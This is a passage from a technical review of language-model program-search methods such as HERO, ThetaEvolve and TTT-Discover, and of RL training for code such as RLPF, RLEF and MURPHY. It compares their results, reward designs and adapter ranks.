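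Testing combinations of edits is useful when the edits interact, for example when a new layout helps only if the optimizer also runs for longer. If their effects always simply added together, three runs, one per edit, would show which to keep. But HERO misses some interactions. If one edit defines a new function and another calls it, the second crashes on its own, and HERO discards it before trying the pair.

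The number of combinations also grows quickly, from seven with three edits to 255 with eight. HERO tests them all when the evaluator takes little compute. Otherwise, it tests a random sample or uses a faster, rougher evaluator.

### HERO's results

On the 26 circles, Fu and colleagues counted the steps each method needed to reach a sum of 2.60, using the model Qwen-Plus. HERO needed far fewer than the other methods. Over 100 steps it also used the fewest tokens per step, because its prompts contain no scored examples or instructions to analyze past results. Because 2.60 is well short of the record, the step counts show a fast start rather than a better final packing.

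The second test was to write programs that play Othello and Battleship. The Othello score is the share of games won against a fixed opponent, and the Battleship score is the share of shots that hit a ship. Each method ran for 60 steps on Othello and 20 on Battleship. ShinkaEvolve is an open-source search designed to need few samples, and EoH is an earlier evolutionary method.

| Task | HERO | OpenEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | EoH | Best-of-N |
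|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, easy | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Othello, hard | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Battleship, easy | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Battleship, hard | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

HERO also led on average when using two other models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2. On hard Othello, it led the best rival by 67 points with DeepSeek and 28 with Kimi.

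The comparison gives every method the same number of steps, but each HERO step uses many more evaluator runs. With five working edits, HERO can test 31 programs in a step where an ordinary evolutionary search tests one. Fu and colleagues reply that each test can be short because HERO only needs to rank programs, but HERO still gets more chances to find a good program.

An ablation helps show where HERO's lead comes from. When HERO applied all the edits together instead of testing combinations, its average fell from 0.61 to 0.46, and its win rate on hard Othello fell from 85% to 44%. Testing combinations therefore accounts for much of the gain. But 0.46 is still above OpenEvolve's 0.36, so something else helps too, perhaps the request for several separate edits. Adding example programs to the prompt lowered the average to 0.55, which suggests HERO loses little by leaving them out.

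The third test was to design an agent scaffold, a program that decides how to call a language model and combine its answers. The searches ran for ten steps on AIME 2025, and Fu and colleagues tested the resulting designs on the 2023 and 2024 competitions. HERO's design solved 28.7% of the problems and the other methods' designs just over 27%, compared with 18.5% for the starting agent. Each competition has 30 problems, so HERO's lead over the other methods is about one problem. HERO's clearer advantage is that it uses fewer model calls, averaging 2.15 compared with 4 for ShinkaEvolve and 5 for OpenEvolve.

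The last task was to write a program that finds the shortest path across a grid with obstacles. All the programs found equally short paths but differed in how many grid positions they had to examine. On one map, HERO's program examined 142, the standard algorithm A* 264 and OpenEvolve's program 361. On the other, the counts were 132, 320 and 491, respectively. Two maps are too few to show that HERO's program is better than A* in general.

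Fu and colleagues expect score history to be essential when the model knows little about a task, because the scores may then be the only guide to what to change. Their experiments use packing, board games and path planning, which are all familiar from textbooks and public code, so they favor a method that relies on what the model already knows.

### Can simple sampling do as well?

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) asked whether elaborate program searches beat much simpler methods. One of their baselines is best-of-N. The other, sequential conditioned sampling, generates 20 programs per round for ten rounds, then starts again from scratch. After the first round, each prompt includes three randomly chosen programs from the previous round and their scores.

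HERO uses the scores to choose the next program but never shows them to the model. Sequential sampling shows the model the scores, but any program that ran successfully can be a parent in the next prompt, whatever its score.

Gideoni and colleagues gave each method $20 of model calls on each of nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. All the methods used Gemini 2.5 models and the same short task descriptions. Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and best-of-N did so on four. The table shows results for four of the nine problems. Heilbronn's problem is to place 11 points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one, here in 11 dimensions.

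| Problem | Best-of-N | Sequential sampling | ShinkaEvolve | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 circles (higher is better) | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63598 | 2.63586 |
| Heilbronn (higher is better) | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0365 |
| Minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.3810 | 0.3809 |
| Kissing number (higher is better) | 438 | 438 | 402 | 593 |

ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so a different run could reverse some of these results. The safest conclusion is that its extra components give it no large advantage at this budget. AlphaEvolve's lead on the kissing number problem is far too big to be luck, but its budget is unknown and was probably much larger, and it may have had expert hints.

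Simple sampling also did well on other tasks. On ten programming contest problems, with 50 programs per method, both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. In ten machine learning competitions, sequential sampling matched or beat AIDE, a system built for such competitions, in six, and best-of-N did so in two. Programs for these competitions almost never ran at first, so in both baselines the model had to read error messages and fix its code until it worked.

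In HERO's Othello experiments, plain sampling (best-of-N) won 36% of its games against the easy opponent, compared with 93% for OpenEvolve. Sampling probably does poorly here because a strong game-playing program takes many successive improvements, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro can write a good circle-packing program from scratch.

*AdaEvolve* (2026) argues that the search algorithm does matter. It tracks each island's recent improvement and gives more of the budget to those that are improving. When an island stalls, AdaEvolve picks its parents at random more often and prompts the model for more unusual programs. If every island stalls, it uses a separate model call to propose new strategies. With the same settings throughout, AdaEvolve outperformed open-source evolutionary systems across 185 problems.

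Those systems can be weak baselines, though. *AdaEvolve* describes OpenEvolve as stalling on the 26-circle puzzle unless someone stops the run after 100 attempts and restarts it with other settings. When Gideoni and colleagues ran OpenEvolve for 300 attempts with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini, it reached 2.541, the same score as a grid drawn by hand. A system that beats OpenEvolve on this puzzle therefore does not necessarily beat best-of-N.

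### The question can matter more than the search

Gideoni and colleagues found larger gains from changing the problem they gave to the search. In one of the nine problems, the uncertainty inequality, the goal is to find a function that makes a certain bound as low as possible. AlphaEvolve's version allows only functions built from a few terms. On that version, AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers allowed more terms and rescaled the formula to avoid numerical errors, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large as the first.

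Hints in the prompt also affect scores. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for the 26 circles recommends particular optimizers and suggests putting larger circles in the middle. ShinkaEvolve reached its best score in all three runs with these hints, but in only one of three with a plain description. The same hints lowered best-of-N's score from 2.632 to 2.626 and sequential sampling's from 2.63590 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect the hints were written to correct ShinkaEvolve's typical mistakes, which the other methods may not make. A system tested with its own prompt can therefore look better for reasons unrelated to its search.

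### When a noisy score picks the winner

Choosing by score works only if the score is reliable. Gideoni and colleagues tested this with agent scaffolds for GPT-4.1 nano. They used AIME 2024 to search for designs and AIME 2025 for the final test. Each design answered the 30 problems three times. The best designs from ShinkaEvolve, best-of-N and an older system called ADAS all scored more than ten points lower on the final test than in the search. Asking the model several times and taking the most common answer scored only about five points lower, and beat all of them.

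The chosen designs' scores also fell when the researchers ran them ten times on the original 2024 problems, so even if AIME 2025 is harder, that can't explain the whole drop. Many of the winners had been lucky. The new scores also showed no difference between ShinkaEvolve and best-of-N, with ShinkaEvolve ahead in 49% of comparisons.

Retesting the most promising designs before choosing one largely solved the problem. With this change, best-of-N found a design about as good as taking the most common of ten answers. HERO faces the same risk because it picks the best of many combinations at every step. When it judged Othello programs on only a handful of games, the programs won nearly all of those games but did worse in later tests. The gap narrowed quickly as each program played more games.

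### What do the edits change?

A run's final score doesn't show whether the search found a new idea or just better settings for an old one. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of 100 attempts each. The runs covered five models, 16 problems from mathematics and programming contests, and four search systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve.

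A language model sorted the edits into nine types, and its labels agreed well with a human's on a sample of 200. The most common type was a change to numeric settings, such as a step size or the number of restarts. Edits that replaced the core algorithm or made the code faster were less common but more likely to raise the score.

Most attempts did not contribute to the best program. On the mathematical problems, that program was typically only six edits away from the starting program, although the run had made about 100 attempts. About 30% of the lines the searches added had appeared earlier among the ancestors of the same program and then been deleted. One run changed an annealing rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988, restored the old value a few attempts later, and then removed and restored it again. The 30% seems to include comments and lines that came back with a different number, so exact repeats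 of working code are probably rarer. Even so, it suggests that the models made poor use of the history, or that the prompts left out the parts they needed.

Pelleriti and colleagues also took 36 points where a run had found a new best program and, for each one, gave a model the same prompt ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, and the new programs typically scored about 76% as high as the original. The prompt had led the model to a decent program, but reaching the record score also depended on luck in sampling, and the archive then kept the record program.

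Finally, they tested how much of the progress came from tuning numeric settings. They took programs from the middle of a run and asked a model once which settings were worth adjusting and over what range. They then tried 24 combinations of settings using Bayesian optimization, a standard method that chooses each new trial from the results of earlier ones. This stage used no language model and left the rest of the program unchanged.

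Tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs tested. Of the 15 tuned programs that were compared with the best program from the whole run, 13 matched or beat it. In the most extreme case, a run on a version of Heilbronn's problem had reached 0.521 after 100 attempts, and tuning one of its intermediate programs raised the score to 0.886.

On these mathematical problems, 24 runs of a conventional optimizer often achieved at least as much as the later part of a search, though the sample was only fifteen programs and the language model still had to write them. Bayesian optimization is also designed to learn from a list of numbers, which language models do much less reliably. Before crediting a long search with a new idea, it is worth tuning one of its earlier programs to see whether it reaches the same score.

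## Training an adapter on many tasks with execution scores

Training on scores from many problems is meant to help the model write better programs for problems it has never seen, without any examples in the prompt, whereas a program search looks for one good program for a single problem.

In *RLPF* (reinforcement learning from performance feedback), Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a model this way to write fast code. They used GRPO to train a rank-32 adapter on Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights. Training took about 75 hours on eight GPUs.

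The tasks come from the PerfCodeBench benchmark. In each task, the model is given a working but slow program (the baseline) and has to write a faster one that gives the same results. The programs are in C, C++, CUDA, Go, Java or Python. Each task also has a fast version written by a human expert (the reference), which isn't in the prompt. The model was trained on 1,413 tasks and tested on 306 from families absent from training. A family is a set of closely related tasks, such as variants of a Java program that counts bits.

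### A reward that also ranks failures

A failed program earns more the further it gets, and a correct program earns more the faster it runs.

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| The response contains no usable program | −0.05 |
| The program doesn't compile | 0.00 |
| It compiles but doesn't run successfully | 0.05 |
| It runs but gives a wrong answer | 0.10 |
| It is correct but no faster than the baseline | 0.15 |
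| It is correct and faster than the baseline | 0.16 + share of the gap closed |
| It is correct and at least as fast as the reference | 1.26 |

The gap is the difference in running time between the baseline and the reference:

share of the gap closed = (baseline time − program's time) / (baseline time − reference time)

Suppose the baseline takes 10 seconds and the reference takes 2. A program that takes 4 seconds closes 6 of the 8 seconds between them, so it scores 0.75 plus a 0.16 bonus for beating the baseline, or 0.91. One that takes 9 seconds scores 0.285, and one that takes 12 scores 0.15. A program that matches the reference scores 1 for closing the gap, plus the 0.16 bonus and another bonus of 0.10.

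The 0.16 bonus is meant to reward small improvements. Every correct program earns at least 0.15, so without the bonus, a program that closed 10% of the gap would earn no more than one slower than the baseline.

Failures need a ranking because GRPO learns only from differences within a group, and a program that doesn't work has no meaningful running time. Before training, Qwen3-32B solved 11.1% of the test tasks. If it had that chance on every attempt at every training task, all eight programs would fail in 39% of groups, and exactly one would be correct in another 39%. With a reward based only on running time, the model would learn nothing when all eight failed, and only that a correct program beats a failed one when exactly one was correct. It could compare the speeds of correct programs only in the remaining 22% of groups, which would contain at least two.

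With the staged reward, a group of failed programs is still useful if they fail at different stages. The reward doesn't help when all eight fail to compile, which was probably common early in training because most of the untrained model's failures were compile failures.

Jing and colleagues also argue that raw running times are hard to compare across tasks, because saving a second matters little on one task and a lot on another. GRPO's scaling already removes part of this problem, but one extreme result can still make the other differences in a group very small. Suppose the reward were simply the speedup, and a group had one failure and three correct programs at 1, 2 and 100 times the baseline's speed. The rewards would be 0, 1, 2 and 100, and the advantages would be −0.60, −0.58, −0.55 and 1.73, so the program that doubled the speed would get almost as low an advantage as the failure. If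 the reference were also 100 times faster than the baseline, RLPF would give the three correct programs rewards of 0.15, 0.67 and 1.26.

### Results on new task families

The paper's two main metrics are the correct-and-runnable rate (CRR) and correctness-gated relative efficiency (CGRE). CRR is the percentage of test tasks for which the model's program runs and passes every correctness check. CGRE is the average share of the gap closed, with failed tasks counted as zero. All figures in the table are percentages.

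| Reward used in training | CRR | Faster than baseline | As fast as reference | CGRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 11.1 | 8.2 | 5.6 | 8.1 |
| Correctness only | 50.0 | 31.7 | 16.3 | 29.0 |
| Running time only | 37.9 | 31.7 | 17.6 | 24.7 |
| Full RLPF reward | 54.6 | 46.4 | 25.8 | 38.6 |
| RLPF without the bonus for beating the baseline | 40.5 | 32.0 | 18.3 | 25.4 |
| RLPF without the bonus for matching the reference | 39.9 | 31.0 | 19.6 | 25.1 |
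| RLPF without the ranking of failures | 39.5 | 31.0 | 19.0 | 24.2 |

The trained model overtook Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had a CGRE of 26.5, but stayed well behind GPT-5.4, at 56.2.

Nearly all of the gain over the untrained model comes from producing more working programs rather than faster ones. Dividing CGRE by CRR gives the share of the gap that the average correct program closed, which was 73% before training and 71% after. The tasks that the untrained model could solve were probably easier, so this comparison may miss some improvement in speed. The prompt includes a correct program, so a model could pass the correctness check by returning that program unchanged. The untrained model's success rate of 11% therefore suggests that it mostly struggled to deliver a complete file that compiled and followed the required format.

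Rewarding speed as well as correctness produced faster programs than rewarding correctness alone. RLPF's programs closed 71% of the gap when they were correct, compared with 58% for correctness-only training, and 85% of them beat the baseline, compared with 63%. RLPF's CGRE was 9.6 points higher, with about 7 points coming from faster programs and the rest from more correct ones. The difference in speed makes sense because a model rewarded only for correctness can earn the full reward by returning the slow program almost unchanged.

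Counting the programs that beat the baseline can overstate progress. The median speedup among RLPF's 142 faster programs was 4.8 times, but 27 of them were less than 5% faster. In one family, 18 of 19 programs beat the baseline but closed only 1% of the gap on average.

### What the ablations can and can't show

Removing any one part of the reward lowered CRR by 14 or 15 points. That is suspicious, because the bonus for matching the expert's speed should have little effect on whether a program compiles. The correctness-only reward has none of these parts, yet it reached 50.0%, about ten points higher than any version with one part removed. Jing and colleagues trained each version once, and they acknowledge that the results don't prove every part is necessary. There are good reasons to rank failures, but this experiment is weak evidence that doing so helps.

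The test tasks are also far from independent. RLPF solved 141 of 143 tasks in ten families that the paper lists, but only 26 of the other 163. The trained model tends to solve either nearly all of a family's tasks or very few of them, and a single family can have 16 or more tasks, which account for over 5 points of CRR. RLPF's lead over the reduced versions is therefore about the size of three families. Its lead in speed over correctness-only training has a clearer explanation, but also depends on a single run of each.

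Another run used the running times of correct programs written by GPT-5.4 in place of the expert's running times. It reached a CRR of 50.3% and a CGRE of 36.5, so the method may not need expert programs if a stronger model is available.

The improvement was much smaller on EffiBench-X, a benchmark that has different problems and doesn't supply a slow program to improve. Jing and colleagues tested the adapter there in five languages, including JavaScript, which was absent from training. The share of problems solved hardly changed. On problems the model solved both before and after training, the new programs were 3.9% faster on average and were faster in 58% of comparisons. With the reduced rewards and the runtime-only reward, the change was between −2.9% and +1.1%. The adapter may have learned a weak general preference for fast code, but the paper doesn't report whether the 3.9% is statistically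 significant.

### Is a small adapter enough?

Jing and colleagues didn't train all the weights for comparison, so we can't tell from their results whether using an adapter limited how much the model improved. Such a comparison takes a lot of GPU memory. Training all the weights of even a 7-billion-weight model can take more than 100 gigabytes, according to *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026).

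Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, compared adapters of several ranks with full training on a coding task. They inserted small bugs into working Python functions and trained Qwen3-4B to fix them while changing as little code as possible. A failed repair scored −0.2. A working repair scored 0.1 minus its excess edits, roughly the share of the code it changed beyond the smallest known fix. A working repair with excess edits above 0.3 therefore scored lower than a failed one, which could not happen in RLPF. They tested the models on 400 functions with kinds of bugs that were absent from training.

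| Adapter rank | Bugs fixed | Excess edits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.8% | 0.166 |
| 8 | 77.5% | 0.112 |
| 16 | 80.5% | 0.087 |
| 32 | 79.5% | 0.065 |
| 64 | 79.7% | 0.051 |
| Full training | 78.2% | 0.050 |

With a reward for correctness alone, excess edits were 0.189. A rank-16 adapter reduced excess edits about three-quarters as much as full training did, and a rank-64 adapter reduced them nearly as much. Rank made less difference to the number of bugs fixed, which stopped rising at rank 16.

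Zhu and colleagues also trained the model to imitate the smallest fixes, without a score. It then fixed 93.2% of the familiar kinds of bug but only 45.8% of the new ones, and its score on a general coding benchmark, LiveCodeBench, fell from 32.6% to 17.7%. Full reinforcement learning fixed 80.2% of the familiar kinds and 78.2% of the new ones, and left the LiveCodeBench score almost unchanged at 33.2%. On this task, training on scores carried over to new problems much better than training on correct answers.

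The weak result at rank 1 contrasts with the mathematics experiments by Thinking Machines, where rank 1 matched full training. One possible reason is the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. Thinking Machines tried a range of learning rates for every rank and compared the best results. The best rate for an adapter was about ten times the best rate for full training, so using the same rate for both would put the adapter at a disadvantage. Placement also matters. Adapters on the attention layers alone did worse than adapters on the layers that hold most of the weights, and in supervised training they did worse even with the same number of trainable parameters.

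A large adapter can also fail badly. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on hard mathematics problems with the same learning rate at every rank. The model solved between 76% and 79% of the problems with adapters of ranks 1 to 32, and 77% with full training. It solved 73% at rank 64, but only 4.7% at rank 128 and 2.3% at rank 256.

Thinking Machines saw no such collapse with the same model and problems from the same collection, so a high rank can't be the whole explanation. The learning rate may also have been too high for the larger adapters. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) found that, with one common way of setting up an adapter, the best learning rate is proportional to 1/√rank, so a rank-64 adapter needs one-eighth the rate of a rank-1 adapter. Kazakov and Javat scaled their adapters in a way meant to remove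 this dependence, at least early in training, so the learning-rate explanation is plausible but unproven. When they doubled the batch size, which also halved the number of updates, the rank-64 result fell from 73% to 9%.

Small adapters sometimes score lower than full training. A rank-8 adapter solved 11.8% of the logic puzzles in Kazakov and Javat's test, and a fully trained model solved 19.1%, in a single run of each. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the two kinds of training produce differently structured weight matrices, so two models with equal scores can still differ internally. RLPF's rank of 32 is in the range that worked well in all three rank comparisons, so a larger adapter is probably not the first thing to try if RLPF's results need improving.

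### Training a model to use feedback

RLPF trains the model to write a good program in one attempt. Another option is to train it to make better use of the error messages from its earlier attempts. This approach combines the two routes, because the feedback goes into the prompt and training on the score changes how the model responds to it.

Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama models on programming contest problems using reinforcement learning with execution feedback (*RLEF*). The model writes a program and a computer runs it on a few public tests. If any test fails, the results and error messages go into the prompt and the model tries again, up to three attempts. A larger set of private tests then determines the reward, which is 1 if the final program passes every test and −1 if it doesn't. Each response without valid code lowers the reward by 0.2. Because the private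 tests never appear in the prompt, the model can't earn the reward by copying expected answers from the feedback.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved with three programs per problem, written either independently or one after another with feedback.

| Model | Independent attempts | Attempts with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 11.8 | 10.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RLEF | 9.7 | 16.0 |
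| Llama 3.1 70B, untrained | 26.2 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, RLEF | 30.3 | 40.1 |

Before training, feedback was no better than starting again. The untrained models often returned the same program even when the mistake was clear from the error message, much like the copying that Kwon and colleagues measured. After training, feedback added about 6 points for the small model and 10 for the large one. Training with feedback was important, because a 70B model trained only on single attempts solved 32.9% when it later received feedback.

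To test whether the trained models used the error messages, Gehring and colleagues replaced them with messages from a faulty program for an unrelated problem. The models repaired far fewer programs. But the chance that at least one of ten conversations produced a correct program fell only slightly, so some of the improvement came from trying more varied programs rather than from using the feedback.

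The skill partly carried over to easier benchmarks. Training raised the 70B model's score with feedback from 75.0% to 80.4% on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, and from 70.2% to 72.2% on the similar MBPP+. Training helped less when the model could make more attempts. With 100 programs per contest problem, ten of which it could submit, the 70B model's success rate rose from 50.3% to 54.5%, a gain of 4 points compared with 13 when it could write only three programs. Gehring and colleagues suspect that training made the outputs less diverse. Such training may therefore help a long search less than it helps a coding assistant that gets only a few tries.

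### Credit for a useful failure

RLEF uses PPO, which needs a second network. A simple GRPO alternative gives every program in a conversation the final program's score. But when a second attempt succeeds, the failed first attempt gets the same credit whether it revealed the bug or the second succeeded despite it.

*MURPHY* (2025) assigns credit using a tree of attempts. The model writes eight programs for a problem, and each program's score is the share of tests it passes. Every program that fails a test goes back into a prompt with its test results, and the model writes eight revisions of it, for up to 72 programs in total. Scores then pass backward through the tree, from the revisions to the programs they revised. Each set of eight programs forms its own GRPO group.

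The paper tests two ways to pass scores back. The first gives a failed program the best score found among itself and its revisions. The second averages its own score with the mean score of its revisions, optionally giving the revisions less weight. Suppose there are two failed programs with two revisions each:

| Program | Own score | Revisions' scores | Credit from the best | Credit from the mean |
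|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.2 and 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The best-score rule favors A because one of its revisions solved the problem, while the mean rule favors B. Under the best-score rule, A can therefore get full credit for a lucky revision, and a program that needed fixing scores as high as one that was right the first time. The best-score rule still did better in the experiments. With that rule, OLMo 2 7B solved 52.2% of HumanEval within three attempts, compared with 41.9% with the mean rule, although the difference was only a point for Qwen3-1.7B.

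*MURPHY* trained three small models on 1,000 programming problems and tested them on two other benchmarks. The next table gives the percentage of problems solved after one attempt and after up to three attempts with feedback. The middle column shows results for the simpler GRPO method, which gives every program in a conversation the final score and also has the model write 72 programs per problem in the first round.

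| Model and benchmark | Untrained | GRPO with the final score | *MURPHY* |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, HumanEval | 37.2 → 46.0 | 39.0 → 41.9 | 45.5 → 52.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B, MBPP | 19.9 → 29.6 | 28.3 → 33.6 | 29.3 → 39.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, HumanEval | 74.2 → 80.1 | 70.3 → 82.1 | 79.7 → 86.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MBPP | 43.5 → 53.9 | 46.0 → 58.5 | 44.7 → 62.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, HumanEval | 90.0 → 93.5 | 89.0 → 93.8 | 92.5 → 95.7 |
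| Qwen3-4B, MBPP | 52.1 → 70.9 | 51.5 → 71.4 | 53.3 → 73.3 |

*MURPHY* had the best result after three attempts in all six rows, by 2 to 6 points. Better first attempts account for much of this result, although the paper attributes it to better use of feedback. On HumanEval, OLMo's first attempt was 8 points better than the untrained model's, and further attempts added 7 points, compared with 9 before training. Only Qwen3-1.7B on MBPP clearly gained more from further attempts after training, with 17 points compared with 10. Stronger first attempts leave fewer problems to fix, so the comparison somewhat understates what the models learned about using feedback.

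On the hard problems in LiveCodeBench, five attempts raised the untrained Qwen3-4B from 10.8% to 19.2% and the trained one from 14.3% to 24.3%. Here too, the trained model already had most of its advantage on the first attempt.

Training on the whole tree takes a lot of computation, so *MURPHY* also tested keeping only the groups of revisions whose scores differed most, since these are the most informative. This cut the programs used for each update from 72 to 40 and made each training step 21% faster, while accuracy after three attempts fell by less than a point. The speedup is modest because the model still has to write all 72 programs, and the computer has to run them, before the groups can be chosen.

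## Training an adapter on a single problem

In test-time training, a model trains on the problem it has to solve. If the goal is a record-setting packing or a faster kernel, only the best program from the run matters, and the researcher can delete the adapter afterward.

Training on a single problem removes some of the usual worries about training. It doesn't matter if a model learning to pack circles loses unrelated skills, such as writing JavaScript. Held-out problems are also unnecessary, because the evaluator checks every answer on the problem being solved. But all the training data comes from the model's own attempts at that problem. If those attempts become too similar, their scores do too, and the model has little left to learn from.

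### ThetaEvolve trains while its archive grows

ThetaEvolve, which Wang and colleagues released in November 2025, adds reinforcement learning to a program search like AlphaEvolve's. At each step it draws 32 programs from an archive, and the model writes 16 edited versions of each. The evaluator scores these 512 programs and the archive stores them. GRPO then compares the 16 versions of each program and updates the model. The next step starts with better programs and an updated model.

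The archive holds up to 10,000 programs, compared with 70 in OpenEvolve. In tests with a frozen model, searches with a small archive progressed faster at first because they kept returning to their best programs. After about 20,000 attempts, they improved little, while searches with a larger archive kept improving.

Once the archive contains strong programs, a model could earn a high score by returning its parent program unchanged. The penalty of −0.3 for repeating any program in the archive prevents this, and it still applies if the model changes only the comments.

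Wang and colleagues ran the search with and without training on two small open models, one with 1.5 billion weights and one with 8 billion. They used the circles and three other mathematical problems. Two are autocorrelation problems, where the goal is to find a function whose convolution with itself, roughly its overlap with a reversed and shifted copy, is as flat as possible in one problem and has as low a peak as possible in the other. The third, the Hadamard problem, is to fill a 29 by 29 grid with +1s and −1s so that its determinant is as large as possible. The table gives the mean and the best of three runs.

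| Model and problem | Trained, mean | Trained, best | Frozen, mean | Frozen, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, 26 circles (higher is better) | 2.3498 | 2.5225 | 2.0991 | 2.2491 |
| 1.5B, third autocorrelation (lower is better) | 1.6412 | 1.6053 | 1.6766 | 1.6123 |
| 1.5B, Hadamard (higher is better) | 0.4808 | 0.5635 | 0.4920 | 0.5375 |
| 8B, 26 circles (higher is better) | 2.6359840 | 2.6359857 | 2.6359541 | 2.6359834 |
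| 8B, third autocorrelation (lower is better) | 1.5210 | 1.4930 | 1.5491 | 1.5084 |
| 8B, second autocorrelation (higher is better) | 0.9444 | 0.9469 | 0.9418 | 0.9434 |
| 8B, Hadamard (higher is better) | 0.5696 | 0.5764 | 0.5515 | 0.5733 |

The frozen runs had more attempts, with three times as many steps for the 1.5B model and 100 steps instead of 65 for the 8B model. Still, the trained runs had a better top score in every row and a better mean in all but one. The exception is the Hadamard problem with the 1.5B model, where the frozen runs averaged 0.492 after 300 steps and the trained runs 0.481 after 100. The frozen runs had averaged only 0.326 after 100 steps, so training mainly made that search faster.

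On the circles, the choice of model mattered more than training. Training raised the small model's mean from 2.10 to 2.35, while the frozen 8B model had a mean of 2.636, almost the record. Training the 8B model added only 0.00003.

The small model's gain on the third autocorrelation problem also depended on how the researchers converted scores into rewards. At first, they mapped the scores onto a scale from 0 to 1 and cubed the result, which makes reward differences large only near the record. This worked for the 8B model. The 1.5B model never got close to the record, and its best trained run with the cube reached 1.6231, worse than the best frozen run. A conversion without the cube gave the 1.6053 in the table. The researchers recommend running the frozen search first and choosing the conversion based on the scores it reaches.

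ThetaEvolve also gives a reason to keep a trained model, since the small model trained on the circle problem did better on other problems too. On average, it often matched or beat models trained directly on those problems, but its best scores improved only slightly. When Wang and colleagues restarted the circle search with this model frozen, scores rose faster than in the original training run but ended slightly lower than with continued training. These results may overstate the benefit because the frozen model came from the best of the training runs. The new problems also used the same archive and edit format. The model may have learned to make useful edits in general, which would help in other searches of this kind but not necessarily in other work.

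### An earlier test with ten runs

The results for EvoTune, a forerunner of ThetaEvolve, come from more repeated runs. In *Algorithm Discovery With LLMs*, Surina, Mansouri and colleagues (2025) alternated a FunSearch-style search with rounds of training, using three models of 1 to 3.8 billion weights. The models wrote heuristics for packing items into bins, solving the traveling salesman problem, and fitting blocks onto a grid.

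EvoTune trains with direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes pairs of outputs for the same prompt and makes the better output in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. DPO uses only the order of the two scores, so a program that scores slightly higher than the other counts as much as one that scores far higher.

Surina and colleagues compared EvoTune with the same search without training, using ten runs of each and up to 22,400 programs per run. They measured the average gap between the 50 best programs and the optimum. EvoTune had the smaller gap in all nine combinations of model and task. With the 1-billion-weight Llama model on bin packing, the gap was 3.73 with training and 4.35 without. In eight of the nine combinations, EvoTune had a smaller gap after 16,000 programs than the search without training had after 22,400, though sometimes only slightly. The comparison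 does not count the computation used for training.

Nearly every training run raised the average score of the programs, but raising the scores of the best ones took careful tuning. Training also tends to make outputs more alike, which hurts a search that depends on variety. To counter this, EvoTune uses a form of DPO that keeps the model close to the original, and starts each round of training from the original weights, using good programs from the entire search.

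### How TTT-Discover works

Yuksekgonul and colleagues designed TTT-Discover (January 2026) to improve the best score directly. It repeats the following steps 50 times:

1. Choose eight starting solutions from a buffer of earlier ones.
2. Have the model write 64 rollouts from each starting solution, or 512 in total.
3. Run them all and give invalid solutions a reward of zero.
4. Add the two best new solutions from each group to the buffer, which keeps the top 1,000.
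5. Update the adapter once, using the rewards from all eight groups.

At the end, it returns the best solution. For the mathematical problems, the buffer stores constructions, such as the heights of a step function, as well as code, so a new program can continue from an earlier construction without rebuilding it.

To choose starting solutions, TTT-Discover adapts a rule called PUCT from DeepMind's Go programs. Each solution s in the buffer gets a priority:

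priority(s) = Q(s) + c × range × P(s) × √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s))

Q(s) is the best reward among the solutions written directly from s, or the reward of s itself if the search hasn't started from s yet. The rest of the formula is a bonus for solutions that the search has rarely started from. P(s) is higher for solutions that rank higher in the buffer, "range" is the difference between the best and worst rewards in the buffer, and T is the total number of starting solutions used so far. n(s) is the number of times the search has started from s or its descendants. The constant c is 1.

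Suppose the buffer holds 200 packings whose rewards span 0.4, and the search has used 99 starting solutions. Packing A has led to a score of 2.61, but the search has started from it or its descendants 15 times. Packing B scores 2.58 and is untried. Both rank near the top, so P is about 0.01 for each. A's bonus is 0.4 × 0.01 × 10 / 16, or 0.0025, and B's is 0.4 × 0.01 × 10 / 1, or 0.04. The rule ranks B higher, at 2.62 against 2.6125 for A.

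TTT-Discover scores a starting solution by the best result it leads to, whereas Go programs score a move by its average result. The search needs only one excellent solution, so a starting point that leads to 63 failures and one record is better than one that leads to 64 decent programs. The selection rule also excludes a chosen solution's ancestors and descendants from the same step, so the eight groups don't all refine one idea.

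### An objective that favors the best score

Instead of the average reward, TTT-Discover raises an entropic objective, the logarithm of the average of exp(βR), where R is the reward. The exponential makes high rewards count for much more than middling ones, and β controls how much more. Each rollout gets a weight, and its advantage is the weight minus 1:

weight = exp(βR) / average of exp(βR) over the group

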